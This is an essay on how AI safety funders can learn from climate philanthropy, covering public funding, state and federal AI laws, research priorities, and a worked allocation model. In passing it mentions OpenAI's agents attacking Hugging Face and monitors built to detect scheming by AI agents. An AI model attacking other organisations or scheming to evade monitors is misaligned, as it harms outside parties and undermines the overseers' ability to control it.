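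At present, though, AI safety philanthropy is large compared with the public programmes. In June 2026 Republican congressman Jay Obernolte and Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan proposed $300 million over three years for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). That is $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient plans to give in 2026. Coefficient's grant to Resolution alone was roughly four times the size of Britain's Alignment Project.

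There seems to be room for more public money. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the Alignment Project received more than 800 applications in its first round and funded 60. Many of the rejected applications may have been weak, since only 101 reached the final stage. A government can also require companies to let its researchers examine their models, which a donor can't do.

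The main objection is time, because ARPA-E took sixteen years to get close to its intended starting budget and AI safety funders may not have that long. Public programmes can also depend on the companies they study. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money, and the institute doesn't say what it would do if a company withdrew.

### Don't stake the field on one bill

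Climate donors put much of their hope in a single cap-and-trade bill, which failed in the Senate. AI governance groups have many more legislatures to try. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites a trade group's count of 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. California passed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans, and New York has passed a similar law. In 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law even though the same trade group had asked him to veto it.

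State laws are a less diversified portfolio than they appear, because Congress could override many of them at once (preemption). In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a law under which states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). The draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI.

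Governance funders may therefore need to spend heavily on one federal fight to protect their gains in many states. Kang's estimates for energy bills suggest that blocking a proposal is easier than passing one, and opponents of preemption have done well so far. 80,000 Hours, whose main funder is Coefficient, counts the campaign against the ten-year ban among the field's most influential donor-funded work. The campaign may have mattered while senators were still undecided, but the 99–1 vote suggests that many had their own reasons to oppose the ban.

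### Prefer measures that can survive an election

In 2025 Congress mostly spared the clean energy credits that Republicans already liked. Berger and Oehlsen similarly want AI safety to keep support from both parties. The main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, had sponsors from both when Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. After Democrats won both houses in November, Trahan began rewriting the bill to protect stronger state laws and require more reporting of safety incidents. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte.

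A stricter bill that only one party supports could have the same weakness as the Inflation Reduction Act. It also might not become law, since the Democrats' 56 Senate seats are too few to end a filibuster and Trump could veto it.

Laws can also weaken without an election. Colorado passed one of the first broad AI laws in 2024. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it, but before any court had ruled, the same governor signed a replacement in 2026 that relies mainly on notices. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports a privacy group's complaint that the replacement removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

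Informal measures are weaker still. Six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors in September 2026, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company could drop its promises even without a change of president.

Durability can also be a disadvantage when technology changes quickly. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected to a freeze on state laws by saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Safety rules can go out of date just as fast. The FRONTIER Act covers only developers that use more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model. If smaller models became dangerous, a durable law with that threshold would miss them. Congress could let an agency update the threshold, but a later administration could use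 the same power to weaken the rules.

### Fund neglected technical research

Climate donors largely ignored nuclear power and carbon capture, both of which have done much worse than solar power. So while AI safety funders should look for neglected ideas, they should not assume that an idea is promising because it is neglected.

Campos and Schiff give two examples of approaches that at most a few dozen people are pursuing. Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent should act when it can't assign precise probabilities. Open Agency Architecture is a proposal for checking an AI system's plans against a formal model of the world. AI safety researchers don't agree on which problems matter most, so a funder can't simply ask independent experts whether a neglected approach is important, as Founders Pledge does with energy technologies.

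But a mistake may cost less in AI safety than in energy, because testing a mathematical idea mostly requires paying salaries, while a reactor design eventually has to be built. The Alignment Project has funded economists who study incentives for AI systems and Stanford researchers who want to make training more predictable. If such projects fail after a year or two, the money lost is small by climate standards, and other funders learn what not to try. The cost rises quickly when an idea needs a lot of computing power.

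### Prepare proposals before the opening comes

ARPA-E and much of the Inflation Reduction Act started as proposals developed before Congress was ready to fund them. AI governance has had two possible openings in 2026, the first in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Notes from the other existential risk* argues that a shock like this is probably not enough on its own, because people start to dispute its meaning and the news moves on. Citing the writer Roman Krznaric, it argues that rapid change needs a crisis, a movement and a set of ideas at the same time.

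The November elections were the second opening, and several proposals were ready. Trahan already had a bill to rewrite. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus to help write laws and respond when AI systems malfunction. In Utah, Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill on safety plans and incident reports that he withdrew earlier in the year.

Opponents can prepare too. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI* reports that Republicans, after failing twice to attach preemption to unrelated bills, hoped to add it to a package on children's online safety. Proposals also go out of date faster in AI than in climate. The plan for ARPA-E was still usable four years after the National Academies published it, but a safety test designed for the AI systems of 2022 would have been of little use in 2026. A funder who wants a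 proposal to be ready has to keep paying someone to revise it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

People want to buy electricity whether or not they care about the climate, so solar power could spread once it became cheap. There are sometimes customers for safety research too. Theorem, which develops ways to check that AI-written code is correct, began as a research nonprofit with Coefficient's support and became a start-up. But a company has less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would mostly harm other people. Effective safety techniques are therefore less likely than solar panels to spread on their own, which strengthens the case for laws.

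AI companies also pay for some safety research. Their joint AI Safety Fund, for example, paid Frontier Model Forum grantees such as Apollo Research to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents. Before funding similar work, a donor should ask whether a company would pay for it anyway. Donations probably make more difference to research that could embarrass a company or delay a product. But Campos and Schiff warn that many funders have close ties to AI companies and may avoid grants that the companies would see as hostile.

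A grant for wind turbines can be wasted, but it rarely increases emissions. AI safety research, by contrast, can make AI systems more useful and so speed up the development that worries funders. Campos and Schiff report that the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure closed a major programme partly because of this concern. They also describe a dispute over Coefficient's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Critics say it helped OpenAI accelerate AI progress. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Coefficient some influence over safety. Policy can also backfire. In 2020 Coefficient's Luke Muehlhauser asked whether stricter rules in the United States and Europe might favour AI development in countries with lower standards.

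AI safety funders may also have much less time than climate funders. Climate strategies typically aim at 2030 or 2050, whereas Coefficient Giving thinks AI could transform society within the next few years. One of its teams plans for that possibility, and the others hedge across different dates. If time is short, building a grassroots movement from nothing or doing research that needs a decade may take too long, and groups that already have staff and contacts would be more valuable.

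Climate donors can measure emissions in tons, but AI safety has no agreed equivalent. If a catastrophe never happens, nobody can say which grant prevented it. Coefficient says it can usually point new donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as its main donor's marginal ones, but outsiders can't check this without a common measure. Counting tons helped climate donors less than one might expect, because they still had to judge a law's odds of passing and who deserved the credit.

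Policy work is more attractive for AI than for climate because only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI systems, so one good law could cover most of them, while billions of people and companies cause emissions. But the AI companies promise large benefits, including cures for diseases, which makes it harder to win support for restraint than it was with coal.

### A worked allocation

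Suppose a funder has $10 million and must choose between two proposals. The first will certainly produce a better method for testing whether an AI system is dangerous. Some companies will use it voluntarily, which is worth 1 point on an invented scale of risk reduction. The second is a campaign for a law that requires outside testing. The law is worth 40 points if it passes and survives, and nothing otherwise.

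Let *x* be the amount by which the campaign raises the law's chance of passing, and *s* the chance that the law survives once passed. The campaign matches the research when:

*x* = 1 ÷ (40 × *s*)

| Chance that the law survives | Increase in its chance of passing needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5 percentage points |
| 50% | 5 percentage points |
| 20% | 12.5 percentage points |

Even the lowest of these would be hard to achieve in Congress. If a lone supporter raised a bill's chances by 0.05 percentage points, Kang's upper limit, the law would have to be worth 2,000 times as much as the research. State legislatures may be more promising. About 12 percent of the state AI bills in the trade group's count became law, so if the law had an even chance of survival, the campaign would have to raise an average bill's chances to about 17 percent. That is a large effect, but not absurd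 for a bill that few people are following. The average is only a rough guide because the count covers AI bills of every kind.

So far we have assumed that the law is worth 40 points with or without the research. In practice, a law that requires testing needs good tests, and a good test is more useful when every company has to use it. The next table changes the values to reflect this.

| | No lasting law | Lasting law |
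|---|---|---|
| No new testing method | 0 | 10 |
| New testing method | 1 | 40 |

If the law has an even chance of surviving and no one develops the new method, the campaign has to add 20 percentage points instead of 5 to match the research. But suppose the funder pays for the method first and then finds another $10 million. With the method available, the law adds 39 points. The campaign then needs to add only about 5 percentage points to match a second research project worth 1 point.

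Research is also worth more when a law is likely anyway. Suppose the law has a 40 percent chance of passing without the funder's help and a 50 percent chance of surviving if it passes, which gives a 20 percent chance of a lasting law. The new method is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 30 = 6.8 points. Without the method, even a campaign that made the law certain to pass would be worth only 3 points.

The funder gets the full 40 points only if the method and the law are in use at the same time. The audit rules in the June draft would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. If the method took four years to develop, the rules would have lapsed before it was ready.
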